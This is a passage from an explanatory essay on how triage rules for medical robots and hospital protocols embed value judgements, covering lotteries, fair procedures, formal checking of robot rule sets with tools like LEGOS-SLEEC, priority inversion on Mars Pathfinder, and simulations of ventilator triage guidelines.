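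The roboticist Arkin makes a version of this argument for armed robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects them to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not to be perfectly ethical. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Designers can build it to have no anger or fear, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin suggests this tendency partly explains why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

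His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. Although they had received ethical training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to.

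These figures show that people break the rules under pressure, but not that a robot would do better. Arkin himself lists unsolved problems, including how to tell combatants from civilians and how to translate treaties into a form a machine can use. His argument also starts from laws that states have already agreed on, so his robot's designers don't have to choose the rules. The designers of a triage robot have much less guidance. The First Geneva Convention allows only "urgent medical reasons" to set the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. That excludes rank and nationality, but leaves open whether B's low chance of survival is a more urgent reason than A's larger gain.

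The bioethicists Wasserman, Persad and Millum (2020) make a similar case for hospital triage protocols in *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19*. They write that the worst way to allocate ventilators would be to leave the decision to the unguided judgement of exhausted, demoralised staff. Even rested doctors would face a conflict, because under ordinary medical ethics, a doctor should act in the interests of the patient she is treating. A doctor with three patients and two ventilators cannot do this for all three, and Wasserman and colleagues consider it unfair for doctors to put their own current patients ahead of everyone else's.

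Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, want guidelines so that doctors don't have to improvise such decisions alone, which could cause them lifelong distress. They suggest that triage officers or committees apply the guidelines. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model hospital policy, assigns this job to a triage team separate from the staff treating the patients. The team gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with lower scores are served first.

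There is less evidence that such protocols work. *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care* asks whether a transparent but ethically problematic protocol, with little evidence that it will achieve its goals, is better or worse than none. It adds that unresolved controversies have arguably limited the use of these protocols.

### Tallest first

Suppose a robot's designers choose the rule "give the dose to the tallest casualty, and draw lots if two are equally tall". The robot's cameras can estimate height, and the rule always produces an answer in time. The designers can publish it, apply it to everyone and explain it in one sentence.

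Public debate would eliminate this rule, because nobody could give a short casualty a good reason for it. So the fourth premise does rule out some options. But treating the most urgent case first, maximising the gain in survival and maximising life-years would all remain, since each has serious defenders, and under these rules the dose still goes to B, A and C respectively. The need to choose quickly is a reason to have some rule, but it doesn't favour any of these three.

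Bioethicists who want protocols largely accept this. Wasserman and colleagues think reasonable people should agree on some points, including that saving more lives matters and that first come, first served is a flawed policy. They think reasonable people can differ on others, such as the conflict between maximising benefits and giving priority to the worst off, which is the conflict between A and B. Emanuel and colleagues similarly say that there are many reasonable ways to balance lives against life-years, and that whoever chooses a balance must apply it consistently. A hospital could meet that requirement by always favouring patients like A or by always favouring patients like C.

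In *Pandemic Justice*, the bioethicist Rhodes agrees with Emanuel's group that hospitals need fair and consistent procedures, but rejects the values the group would build into them. The group combines maximising benefits, treating people equally, rewarding those who help others and prioritising the worst off. Rhodes calls these values inconsistent. She would use what she calls triage, which excludes the few patients least likely to survive and then treats everyone else, starting with the most urgent cases. She sees no point in ranking the remaining patients by small differences, such as whether someone is likely to live 11 months or 12.

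In the single-dose example, Emanuel's group would probably choose A, because that saves the most lives on average. Under Rhodes's method, the choice depends on the cut-off. B's chance of survival with the dose is 0.45. If the cut-off is 0.40, B stays on the list and gets the dose as the most urgent case. If it is 0.50, the robot excludes B and gives the dose to A, the next most urgent. Rhodes would set a stricter cut-off as the shortage got worse, but someone would still have to choose the number.

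Her charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. Emanuel and colleagues would treat the sickest or youngest first only when doing so also maximises benefits, so these values can't conflict in their scheme. But this means that concern for the worst off never changes the outcome when it would reduce the total benefit. Someone who thinks B has the strongest claim could reasonably say that Emanuel and colleagues have abandoned that concern instead of balancing it against other values.

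Townsend's team, which devised the curtain rule for the dressing robot, thought it implausible that handing a complex moral issue to a machine would resolve it. The team expected people who disagreed about the issue to start disagreeing about whether the machine and its outputs were legitimate. The patients who challenged the liver score and the pilots who challenged the drone proposal were doing something close to this.

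In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt compared ways of allocating goods whose scarcity leads to deaths, including markets, political decisions and lotteries. Most of their examples come from medical technology, as Kirkus Reviews (1978) noted. They argued that every method damages some value that society wants to keep, so societies tend to adopt one method, become uncomfortable with the damage and move on to another. This is a reason to expect that no method will settle the value question permanently.

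Calabresi and Bobbitt also separated the decision about how much of a good to provide from the decision about who gets it. In 1972 Congress extended federal health insurance to most Americans with kidney failure, which removed much of the need for choices like those of the Seattle dialysis committees. Debating the robot's allocation rule can distract people from the earlier decision to send it out with one dose. If it could have carried three, its designers would have done more good by adding two doses than by refining the ranking.

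### What changes when the judgement moves

A fixed rule can be worth having even if it only moves the value judgement. Hall (1997) compares three possible decision-makers for rationing health care: patients who pay for themselves, officials who set limits, and doctors at the bedside. A programmed rule gives some of that power to designers and whoever approves their work. They can take months over a choice that a medic would have to make in seconds. Because they don't know who will be hurt, they can't favour a friend or the patient who pleads most persuasively.

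Moving the judgement also lets people control what information the decision uses. In a letter responding to Emanuel's group, Brown and Goodwin suggest withholding race, socioeconomic status, insurance status and disabilities unrelated to prognosis from triage committees. Designers could likewise leave these facts out of a robot's inputs. But Brown and Goodwin also suggest that committees could instead explicitly balance prognosis against social justice. This would probably require some of the facts that the first proposal withholds, so deciding which facts a robot receives is a value judgement too.

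A fixed rule also makes mistakes uniform. A hundred robots that share a badly chosen limit will all fail the same kind of casualty, while a hundred medics who misjudge urgency will probably make different mistakes. A shared error can do more harm before anyone notices it, but it is also easier to find in the records and to correct everywhere at once.

Legal scholars have studied what people gain and lose by deciding early. They call a law a rule if its content is set before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard if its content is set afterwards, as when a judge decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to act as a law intends if they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires.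 A detailed rule is therefore most worthwhile when many cases are similar, because its writers do the hard work only once.

But a rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover. Suppose A has a dose of the same drug in a coat pocket. A medic who noticed it could give A that dose and give the robot's dose to B. A robot whose rule is to maximise the gain in survival would give its own dose to A, and B would probably die with the second dose unused.

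Deciding early does not by itself cause this mistake. Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a law is and when it gets its details are separate questions. The designers could have added "unless the casualty is carrying the drug" to the rule. But they would have had to think of the possibility and give the robot a way to search pockets, while a medic at the scene only has to notice the drug.

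The comparison changes when a machine has to apply the standard, because the alternative to a written rule is then often an unwritten one. A legislature can write "reasonable" and leave the meaning to a judge, but if designers tell a robot to "give the dose where it will do the most good", something in the program has to determine what counts as good. That may be an engineer's default setting, or a language model's tendency to put age before drinking habits or the reverse. A language model might detect the drug in A's pocket, which is an advantage over a short list of rules. But its way of weighing years against survival was largely set before it encountered the casualties, even though nobody wrote it down or approved it.

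Writing a rule in code doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about the value judgement in it either. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that used algorithms to allocate resources such as medical care, organs, housing and disaster relief. Only 32% gave ethical grounds for what the algorithm maximised or minimised, even though the reviewers counted an argument, experts' preferences or a reference to existing guidelines as grounds. About 20% addressed whether people could understand the algorithm's decisions, and three papers checked for bias.

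A technical goal can set a priority rule without stating it. One goal in these papers is to minimise the average waiting time. Suppose a surgeon has two patients, one who needs a ten-minute operation and one who needs an hour. If the short operation goes first, the patients wait zero and ten minutes, an average of five. If the long one goes first, the average is 30 minutes. A program that minimises the average will therefore put the quick case first, even if the patient who needs an hour is much sicker.

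Among papers that reported figures, the algorithms cut waiting times by 49% and raised survival by 20% on average, compared with existing methods. But Esnaashari and colleagues note that papers of this kind usually judge an algorithm against the goal it was built to meet. The surgeon's program would score well on waiting time, but the evaluation would not show who had waited.

The review covers research published between 2020 and 2023, not systems in use, and some researchers may have had good reasons they left out of their papers. Still, the fourth premise holds only if people can see and debate the choice. When a paper gives no reason for its goal, the designers have made the judgement without the public scrutiny that was supposed to justify moving it to them.

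### Is a lottery neutral?

If people can't agree on a ranking, drawing lots seems to avoid taking sides. The philosopher John Taurek defended a version of this idea in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that each of the five would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer a loss five times as large, so there is no combined loss to outweigh the one person's.

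Tossing the coin saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five saves five. Most ethicists think this difference matters. Wasserman and colleagues say that many ethical theories support saving the greater number. They note that even the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who questioned whether there is a duty to do so, accepted that a group's larger size is a good reason to help it. A robot that tossed Taurek's coin would be taking the less popular side in this dispute.

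The philosopher John Broome gave lotteries a different justification in his essay *Fairness* (1990). He distinguished claims, which are reasons to give something to a person because it is owed to them, from other reasons, such as how useful that person would be to others. Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, an equal chance is a partial substitute for an equal share. Unequal claims can call for unequal chances. Broome also thought other considerations, such as the total benefit, could outweigh fairness.

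To apply this to the single dose, the designers must decide what makes a claim strong. The table shows each casualty's chance under different measures of strength, with chances proportional to the measure used and percentages rounded.

| What sets the chances | A | B | C | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all claims are equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.35 |
| Gain in survival | 42% | 33% | 25% | 1.37 |
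| Risk of death without the dose | 34% | 46% | 20% | 1.36 |
| Expected life-years gained | 16% | 38% | 47% | 1.32 |
| No lottery, highest gain wins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.45 |

A's chance in the lotteries ranges from 16% to 42%, depending on the measure. The equal lottery also depends on the judgement that none of these differences affects the strength of a claim. All four lotteries save fewer people on average than giving the dose to A, so the designers have to decide how many lives a fairer chance is worth.

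Emanuel and colleagues, like Persad's group in 2009, keep lotteries for patients with similar prospects. One reason they give is that time pressure and limited information make finer distinctions unreliable. That reason also applies to a robot that often misreads a casualty's condition. Its engineers can measure how large its errors are and use this to help decide which differences to ignore. But the measurements alone don't determine how large a difference the robot should ignore. If its estimates are right on average, a lottery between A and B still saves an average of 0.05 fewer lives than choosing A. Whether equal treatment is worth that loss is part of the original dispute.

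### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about the right rule might still agree on a fair way to choose one. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea for health insurers that had to limit treatment. They called it "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions, which a robot's designers could apply as follows:

| Condition | What it requires | For the robot with one dose |
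|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and reasons | Publish the thresholds and weights as well as the general aim |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Height is out, but urgency, gain and life-years may all remain |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions, and decision-makers can change them | Review the rule after each use |
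| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | A regulator or hospital checks the designers' work |

This procedure is meant to give a casualty who loses out a reason to accept the rule as legitimate, even if they don't think the rule is right. That aim is weaker but more realistic than proving that A should come before B.

Emanuel and colleagues similarly ask for transparent procedures that include clinicians, patients, public officials and others whom the decisions affect. Because time is short, they would limit appeals to procedural mistakes. Appeals could do even less when a robot allocates doses at a crash site. Nobody can take back a dose after the robot has injected it, so an appeal could change only the rule for future cases. To make such appeals possible, the robot would have to record its estimates and the clause it applied.

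The relevance condition causes more trouble, because people also disagree about which reasons are relevant. Emanuel's group would give some priority to health workers for the risks they took and to people who volunteered for medical research. Rhodes says rewarding past contributions violates medicine's commitment to treat patients without judging them. Each side could follow the procedure sincerely and still want to exclude a reason the other accepts. A vote could end the argument, but someone would have to decide who votes, and nobody knows who the future casualties will be.

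The procedure therefore can't replace the value judgement, though it makes some abuses harder. An engineer who had to publish a reason for minimising average waiting time would at least have to explain to sicker patients why quick cases go first. Daniels and Sabin's approach also lets a group act while its members still disagree. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot, which is safer when people can do the job themselves, but people may die if the robot is the only help that can arrive in time.

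### Leaving some conflicts to people

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a conflict like the one in Baldi and colleagues' example, in which a care robot's user does not want to take a medicine. The right response may depend on whether the medicine is critical. Townsend and colleagues leave the moral choice to human stakeholders, and the robot carries it out by following rules with defeaters that people wrote beforehand.

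Townsend and colleagues use decision ladders to find out what the stakeholders would choose. These diagrams break a decision into stages of gathering and processing information. Townsend and colleagues don't claim that the resulting choice is morally correct. The result is still a fixed rule, so involving people at the design stage doesn't remove the problem of disagreement, but it does give the judgement to identifiable people who can be asked for their reasons.

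They also suggest that stakeholders use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing principles as if they did not know their own place in society. They cite experiments in which people behind such a veil were more likely to choose principles that favoured the worst off, and risk aversion did not seem to fully explain the result.

The veil removes self-interest from the choice, but impartial people can still disagree about who should get the single dose. If the stakeholders thought they were equally likely to turn out to be A, B or C and wanted the best average chance of survival, they would give the dose to A. Their average chance would be 0.48, compared with 0.45 if B got it and 0.42 if C did. If they wanted to make the worst position as good as possible, they would choose B, because the lowest of the three chances would be 0.30, compared with 0.05 if A or C got the dose. The economist John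 Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising the average, while Rawls used his to defend priority for the worst off.

A robot could also ask a person at the time. Jens Rasmussen's model of human performance, which Townsend and colleagues use, offers one way to decide when. In familiar situations, people can follow stored rules. In unfamiliar ones, they have to work out what to do from their goals and the likely consequences. Designers could have the robot follow its rules in ordinary cases and refer the unusual ones to a medic. In the notation used for the care robots, a referral rule might be:

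```
when RankingUnclear
then ObtainMedicChoice within 30 seconds
otherwise DrawLots within 1 second
```

Someone still has to define what counts as an unclear ranking, choose the 30-second limit and decide what happens if nobody answers. If the radio fails, the robot will draw lots, so stakeholders who think B should come first need to object to the rule's last line before the robot leaves.

The medic who does answer has half a minute to choose between people she may see only as pins on a tablet. She is under the same pressure that led bioethicists to want protocols, and she may know less than she would at the bedside. Referral works better when waiting does little harm. If the care robot's user refuses a vitamin tablet, the robot can leave the decision until a nurse is free, but for a medicine that must be taken within minutes, it will probably need an answer that people agreed on beforehand.

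## Can a rule set be checked for faults before use?

An agreed answer is useless if the rules stop the robot from carrying it out. Doctors, lawyers and engineers often write different rules for the same robot, and two rules that each make sense may be impossible to obey together. Software can search for such faults before the rules are put into use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the "when, then, unless" rules used for the care robots for five kinds of fault.

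### Five faults

The examples below are for a robot that carries several doses.

**Vacuous conflict** means that triggering a rule always forces the robot to break some rule.

```
when CasualtyFound then GiveDose within 5 minutes
when CasualtyFound then not GiveDose within 10 minutes
```

Perhaps one rule writer wanted fast treatment and another wanted the robot to survey the area first. Every casualty triggers both rules, so the robot cannot obey both.

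**Situational conflict** means that rules clash only after certain events.

```
when CasualtyFound then GiveDose within 5 minutes
when RecallOrdered then not GiveDose within 10 minutes
```

If the base recalls the robot at minute 0 and the robot finds a casualty at minute 2, the robot must give the dose by minute 7, but the ban lasts until minute 10. If the robot finds the casualty at minute 6, it can wait for the ban to end and still meet the deadline.

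**Redundancy** means that deleting a rule would not allow the robot to do anything new.

```
when CasualtyFound then GiveDose within 5 minutes
when CasualtyFound and urgent then GiveDose within 8 minutes
```

Redundant rules can be harmless, but this one looks like a mistake. It was presumably meant to get urgent casualties treated faster than everyone else, but it has no such effect.

**Insufficiency** means that the robot can obey every rule and still do something that the authors listed as a concern.

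```
rule:    when CasualtyFound then GiveDose within 5 minutes
concern: exists GiveDose and casualtyRefuses
```

**Over-restrictiveness** means that the rules prevent something the robot is supposed to be able to do.

```
rule:    when CasualtyFound then not GiveDose within 30 minutes
purpose: exists CasualtyFound while GiveDose within 10 minutes
```

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, recommend repairing conflicts first, because a conflict can hide other faults. If the rules conflict whenever the robot finds a casualty, the robot can't obey them in any history where it finds one. A search for histories in which the robot obeys the rules but mistreats a casualty it has found will therefore return nothing.

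### From rules to a diagnosis

The tool translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of logical statements are all true. Each fault corresponds to a different question:

| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Can the rule's trigger occur while the robot obeys every rule? | No |
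| Situational conflict | Can a history with no broken rules trigger a rule whose response is blocked? | Yes |
| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can the concern occur while the robot obeys every rule? | Yes |
| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot achieve the purpose while obeying every rule? | No |

The rules for the robot with one dose show how a check works. T3 stops the robot from ranking the casualties again too soon, and T4 makes it rank them again if someone refuses the drug. Suppose an early draft of T4 allowed only ten seconds for the new ranking:

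```
T3  when DoseAssigned then not RankAgain within 20 seconds
T4  when ReachedCasualty then GiveDose within 10 seconds
      unless casualtyRefuses then RankAgain within 10 seconds
```

1. **Translate the rules.** If the robot assigns the dose at time *a*, T3 forbids a new ranking from *a* to *a* + 20. If it reaches a casualty who refuses at time *r*, T4 requires a new ranking between *r* and *r* + 10.
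2. **Ask whether a conflict is possible.** The robot is trapped if the ban covers the whole period allowed for the new ranking, which means that *a* ≤ *r* and *r* + 10 ≤ *a* + 20.
3. **Solve.** These conditions hold if *a* = 0 and *r* = 5, so the solver answers yes.
4. **Read the diagnosis.** The tool shows the history (dose assigned at 0 seconds, refusal at 5 seconds, new ranking blocked) and highlights the clauses of T3 and T4 that clash.

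The 30-second deadline in the finished version of T4 removes this conflict, but the tool could still report another. Suppose a casualty refuses at second 25, and the robot assigns the dose again at second 40 without ranking the casualties again. T3 then forbids ranking until second 60, but T4 requires it by second 55. This could not happen with the real robot, which assigns a dose only after ranking the casualties. The solver has not been given this fact, so the designers would have to add it or dismiss the warning.

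If the solver finds that a situation is impossible, it produces a proof instead of a history, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules that the proof used.

Calinescu and colleagues compare this approach with an older one that checks rules in pairs, which can miss a conflict among three rules. Suppose a robot must assign a dose within five minutes of finding a casualty, must give it within five minutes of assigning it, and must not give it within ten minutes of finding the casualty. The robot can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

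LEGOS-SLEEC considers the whole rule set, but it can miss some situational conflicts. Feng and colleagues designed its search for these conflicts to find cases in which a ban directly blocks a required response, and it does not cover conflicts that arise in other ways.

Removing a conflict can also have drawbacks. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, a person on the floor declines help, which temporarily bars the care robot from calling emergency support. If a smoke alarm then sounds, another rule requires a call within two minutes. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute so that the robot can obey both rules, but it might still have to wait up to a minute before reporting a fire.

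### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tried an earlier version of the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a forest drone and DAISY, which guides patients through triage in a hospital emergency department. Eight people wrote 233 rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand first. The tool then took less than a minute per system and found these faults:

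| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |

These total 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for the same number of rules. The stakeholders dismissed another six warnings about insufficiency as spurious. They added a rule in 60% of repairs and deleted one in 10%.

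The eight stakeholders were also co-authors of the paper, and no comparison group worked without the tool. The results show that faults can survive a careful manual review, but they don't show that teams using the tool end up with better rules.

The count of zero vacuous conflicts also depended on the information given to the solver, which treats event names as labels without meaning. One rule might require a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, while another requires it to send the user a warning. A person would notice this conflict, but the solver can detect it only if someone specifies that the two actions are incompatible.

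Feng, Marsso and colleagues had a language model propose such relations for the same nine systems. It proposed 103, and the stakeholders judged 53 of them correct. Adding the correct ones to the rules exposed 13 more faults, including six vacuous conflicts, five of them in DAISY. The model found relations that people had left unstated, but it was wrong so often that people had to check every suggestion.

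Language models can also help people understand a fault after the solver has found it. Kleijwegt and colleagues gave a model the rules, a description of the robot and the history in which the rules clashed. The model explained the clash in plain language and suggested two repairs. In their study, two small groups each had 25 minutes to fix four faults. With the model, one group fixed all four in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, both ran out of time after fixing two.

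Each group used the model on its first task and worked without it on its second, so practice should have helped the unaided attempts. But two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is. The participants also had to resubmit their repaired rules to the checker, which would catch a suggestion that left the conflict in place. It might not catch a harmful repair, because deleting the rule that protects people who refuse treatment also removes any conflict with it.

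### Checking an agent's choices

Even if the rules are consistent, a robot's program may not follow them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for a home robot that had to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. The engineers had mistakenly made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. A model checker, which explores every possible run, found one in which the robot called for help too late because it was fetching ingredients for a meal.

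Model checking can also test an agent that compares ethical principles for itself. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It may have up to four options:

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
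| Field with power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |

The model checker tried every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field. Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines violate the same principle, so the policy does not rank one above the other, and the aircraft needs a tie-break if those are the best options left.

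*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states the general property that such checks establish: if the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, all the other available plans were worse. "Worse" here means worse according to the agent's policy, so the checks don't show that the policy itself is good.

Dennis and Fisher helped build a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. The home followed the principle of double effect, which allows a good action to have a bad side effect but forbids using something bad as a means to a good result. The designers had given electric light a small negative score because it uses resources. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so the program classed the lighting as a bad means to a good result and ruled out the evacuation plan.

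The program applied the principle as the designers had written it, so checking only whether it followed the theory would not have found the fault. The fault appears when someone checks a specific requirement, for example that the home must always evacuate people from a fire, day or night. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend both kinds of check. They also report that the system's developers could not agree on how to resolve the problem.

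Checking a whole robot is much harder than checking the part that makes decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that full formal verification of a complete, complex system is unlikely to be realistic, partly because some components do not use explicit symbols. A model checker can test how the robot responds to the report "casualty refuses", but this does not show whether its speech software transcribed the casualty's words correctly.

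### Safe, never stuck and still unfair

A priority system should have at least three properties, and checking for one does not establish the others:

| Property | What it means | How a robot with many doses could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nothing forbidden happens | It gives a dose to someone who refuses |
| Freedom from deadlock | The system can always continue | It has no permitted action left |
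| Freedom from starvation | Everyone who keeps waiting is eventually served | It serves newcomers forever and never reaches Ana |

A robot that never gives anyone a dose is safe in this sense. One that gives a dose to everyone except Ana can be safe and never get stuck.

Conflicting rules can cause deadlock. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a health monitor whose wearer restricts consent while it is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the tracking and another forbids it, so the controller is blocked.

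Starvation is harder to observe, because the robot might still serve Ana tomorrow, however long she has waited. In temporal logic, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", the requirement is □(*Ana waits* → ◇*Ana is served*). The care robots' rule language describes finite histories, so its users must choose a deadline instead. They could list `exists AnaWaits while not ServeAna within 24 hours` as a concern and run the insufficiency check. Each claimant needs a separate event, because serving someone else could satisfy a general "somebody was served" while Ana still waits.

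### How waiting can earn priority

Strict priority causes starvation when high-ranked claims keep arriving. Suppose a clinic receives one dose an hour and always treats an urgent patient before a routine one. At most one urgent patient arrives each hour. A routine patient gets the first dose that no urgent patient needs:

| Chance of an urgent arrival each hour | Average number of doses until the routine patient gets one |
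|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | Never |

The average is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of an urgent arrival. The clinic could test its rule during a quiet week and see no sign of starvation.

The usual fix is ageing, which raises a claim's priority the longer it waits. Suppose urgent patients start with 10 points and routine patients with 4, and everyone gains a point for each hour of waiting. A routine patient ties with a new urgent arrival after six hours, and after seven has 11 points and gets the dose, even if urgent patients arrive every hour.

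Because everyone gains points at the same rate, this rule is equivalent to first come, first served with a six-hour head start for urgent patients. Only a limited number of people can stay ahead of any routine patient, so nobody waits forever as long as doses keep coming. But the rule also brings back some of the unfairness of rewarding people who can reach the queue early.

Ageing doesn't create more doses. If an urgent patient arrives every hour, the one who loses a dose to the routine patient has to wait an hour, and so does every urgent patient after that. If more routine patients join, the waits keep growing. Setting the points also involves a value judgement. With half a point per hour instead of one, urgent patients would have a 12-hour head start, and more routine patients might die waiting.

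### A low priority that blocks a high one

A high-ranked claimant can also wait too long because a lower-ranked one is holding something it needs. This is called priority inversion, and it caused the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander to restart repeatedly in 1997.

The lander's computer ran its tasks in strict order of priority. A high-priority task managed the data bus, which carried information between parts of the spacecraft. A low-priority task collected weather data. Both sometimes needed the same lock, which only one task could hold at a time, and the fault went like this:

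1. The weather task took the lock.
2. The bus task needed the lock and had to wait.
3. Medium-priority tasks, which didn't need the lock, interrupted the weather task because they ranked above it.
4. The weather task could not finish and release the lock, so the bus task missed its deadline.
5. Another part of the software detected the missed deadline and restarted the computer.

Mars Pathfinder's computer followed its priority order at every step, yet the medium-priority tasks in effect went ahead of the high-priority one. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, later wrote that the team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. The fault depended on several tasks coinciding in a particular way, which an ordinary test can easily miss. A model checker can search for such a combination if its model includes the tasks and the lock.

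Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent the lander a change that turned on priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. Suppose the weather task needs two more seconds with the lock, and medium-priority work would take ten. The bus task would wait 12 seconds without inheritance but only two with it, because the weather task would finish with the lock before the medium-priority work ran.

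The same thing could happen in a hospital with one scanner and one technician. Suppose an urgent patient needs the scanner while a routine patient is halfway through a scan. If the technician leaves to help a moderately urgent patient who doesn't need the scanner, the urgent patient has to wait for both of the others. The ranking seems to justify leaving, because the moderately urgent patient outranks the routine one. Under priority inheritance, the technician would finish the routine scan first.

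### An unjust rule can pass

The rule that gives the dose to the tallest casualty could pass all five of LEGOS-SLEEC's checks. It need not conflict with anything or repeat another rule, and it lets the robot deliver the dose. The insufficiency check would find a problem only if someone had listed a relevant concern, such as a short casualty going without while a taller one gets the dose. The solver also uses whatever definition of "urgent" the designers supply, so it cannot detect a limit set in the wrong place.

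A proof can give two people the same guarantee even though the robot does not give them an equal chance of rescue. When Dennis and colleagues checked the simulated robot with two humans and a hole, they could not prove that neither human would fall in. They proved something weaker for each human: if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell. Only human 2 ever fell in, but both guarantees still held because they did not apply when the hole blocked the robot's path.

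## How are the effects of a rule tested?

Logical checks don't always reveal whom a rule helps and harms. To find that out, researchers have to apply the rule to cases and look at the results. The Bristol team did this with robots in an arena, and the UK's liver scheme monitors what happens to the patients it ranks. Four other methods need neither a robot nor a real shortage:

| Method | What researchers vary | What they measure | Standard of success |
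|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a rule on past patients | The rule and the size of the supply | Estimated deaths, and who goes without | Fewer deaths, or smaller gaps between groups |
| Comparison with a chosen decision-maker | The value a model has to follow | How often its choices fit that value | Labels that researchers gave the choices |
| Trials with people | How people and software divide the decisions | Compliance with guidelines, survival, people's experience | Mainly an expert's verdict on each decision |
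| Generated conflict cases | Which values clash | How far models' answers differ, and whether they comply | The developer's own written rules |

### Replaying a rule on past patients

New York State published guidelines for a ventilator shortage in 2015, but no hospital had used them when COVID-19 arrived. Doctors can't ethically refuse people ventilators just to test a guideline. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested the guidelines on the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at three Bronx hospitals between March and May 2020. The hospitals found enough ventilators for everyone, with up to 253 in use at once, but 543 of the patients died.

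The simulation gives the same hospitals fewer ventilators. For every two-hour period, it draws new arrivals at random from the real patients. Everyone who needs a ventilator gets one until they run out, and then a rule takes over:

- **First come, first served** gives a new patient a ventilator only if a machine is free.
- **The New York rule** sorts patients into low, medium and high priority, using the SOFA score of organ failure. It does this when they first need a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. Low-priority patients get no ventilator or lose the one they have, and medium-priority patients can lose theirs to high-priority ones.
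- **A tree rule** is a short series of yes-or-no questions that the team's program worked out from the records. The simplest version excludes patients who score at least 11 at first or at least 10 at a later check.

These are the average results with 180 ventilators:

| Rule | Estimated deaths | Deaths above the 543 observed |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York rule | 582.9 | 39.9 |
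| Tree rule | 574.1 | 31.1 |

The New York rule, which uses scores and reassessments, saved two or three more people than a simple queue did. The tree rule led to 22% fewer deaths from the shortage than the New York rule.

The New York rule did badly because it often excluded the wrong people at the start. Over 40% of the patients it would have excluded when they first needed a ventilator actually survived, compared with 32.7% of all the patients. Excluding people at random would have been better at that stage. The rule worked better at the later checks, after patients had spent at least two days on a ventilator.

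*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* found a similar problem with 674 patients. The rule moved ventilators towards people who were less likely to survive. Of the patients who lost a ventilator or never got one in the simulation, 44.4% would have survived with one, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator.

The tree rule had an advantage in the first study, because the team built it and tested it on the same 807 patients. A rule can fit the peculiarities of the patients used to build it, so a test on another hospital's records would be stronger evidence. Grand-Clément and colleagues say that the model needs new data for each disease. They also found that using more information didn't necessarily save more lives. A tree that used age as well as the SOFA score led to more deaths, mainly because it excluded about 234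 patients instead of 192.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

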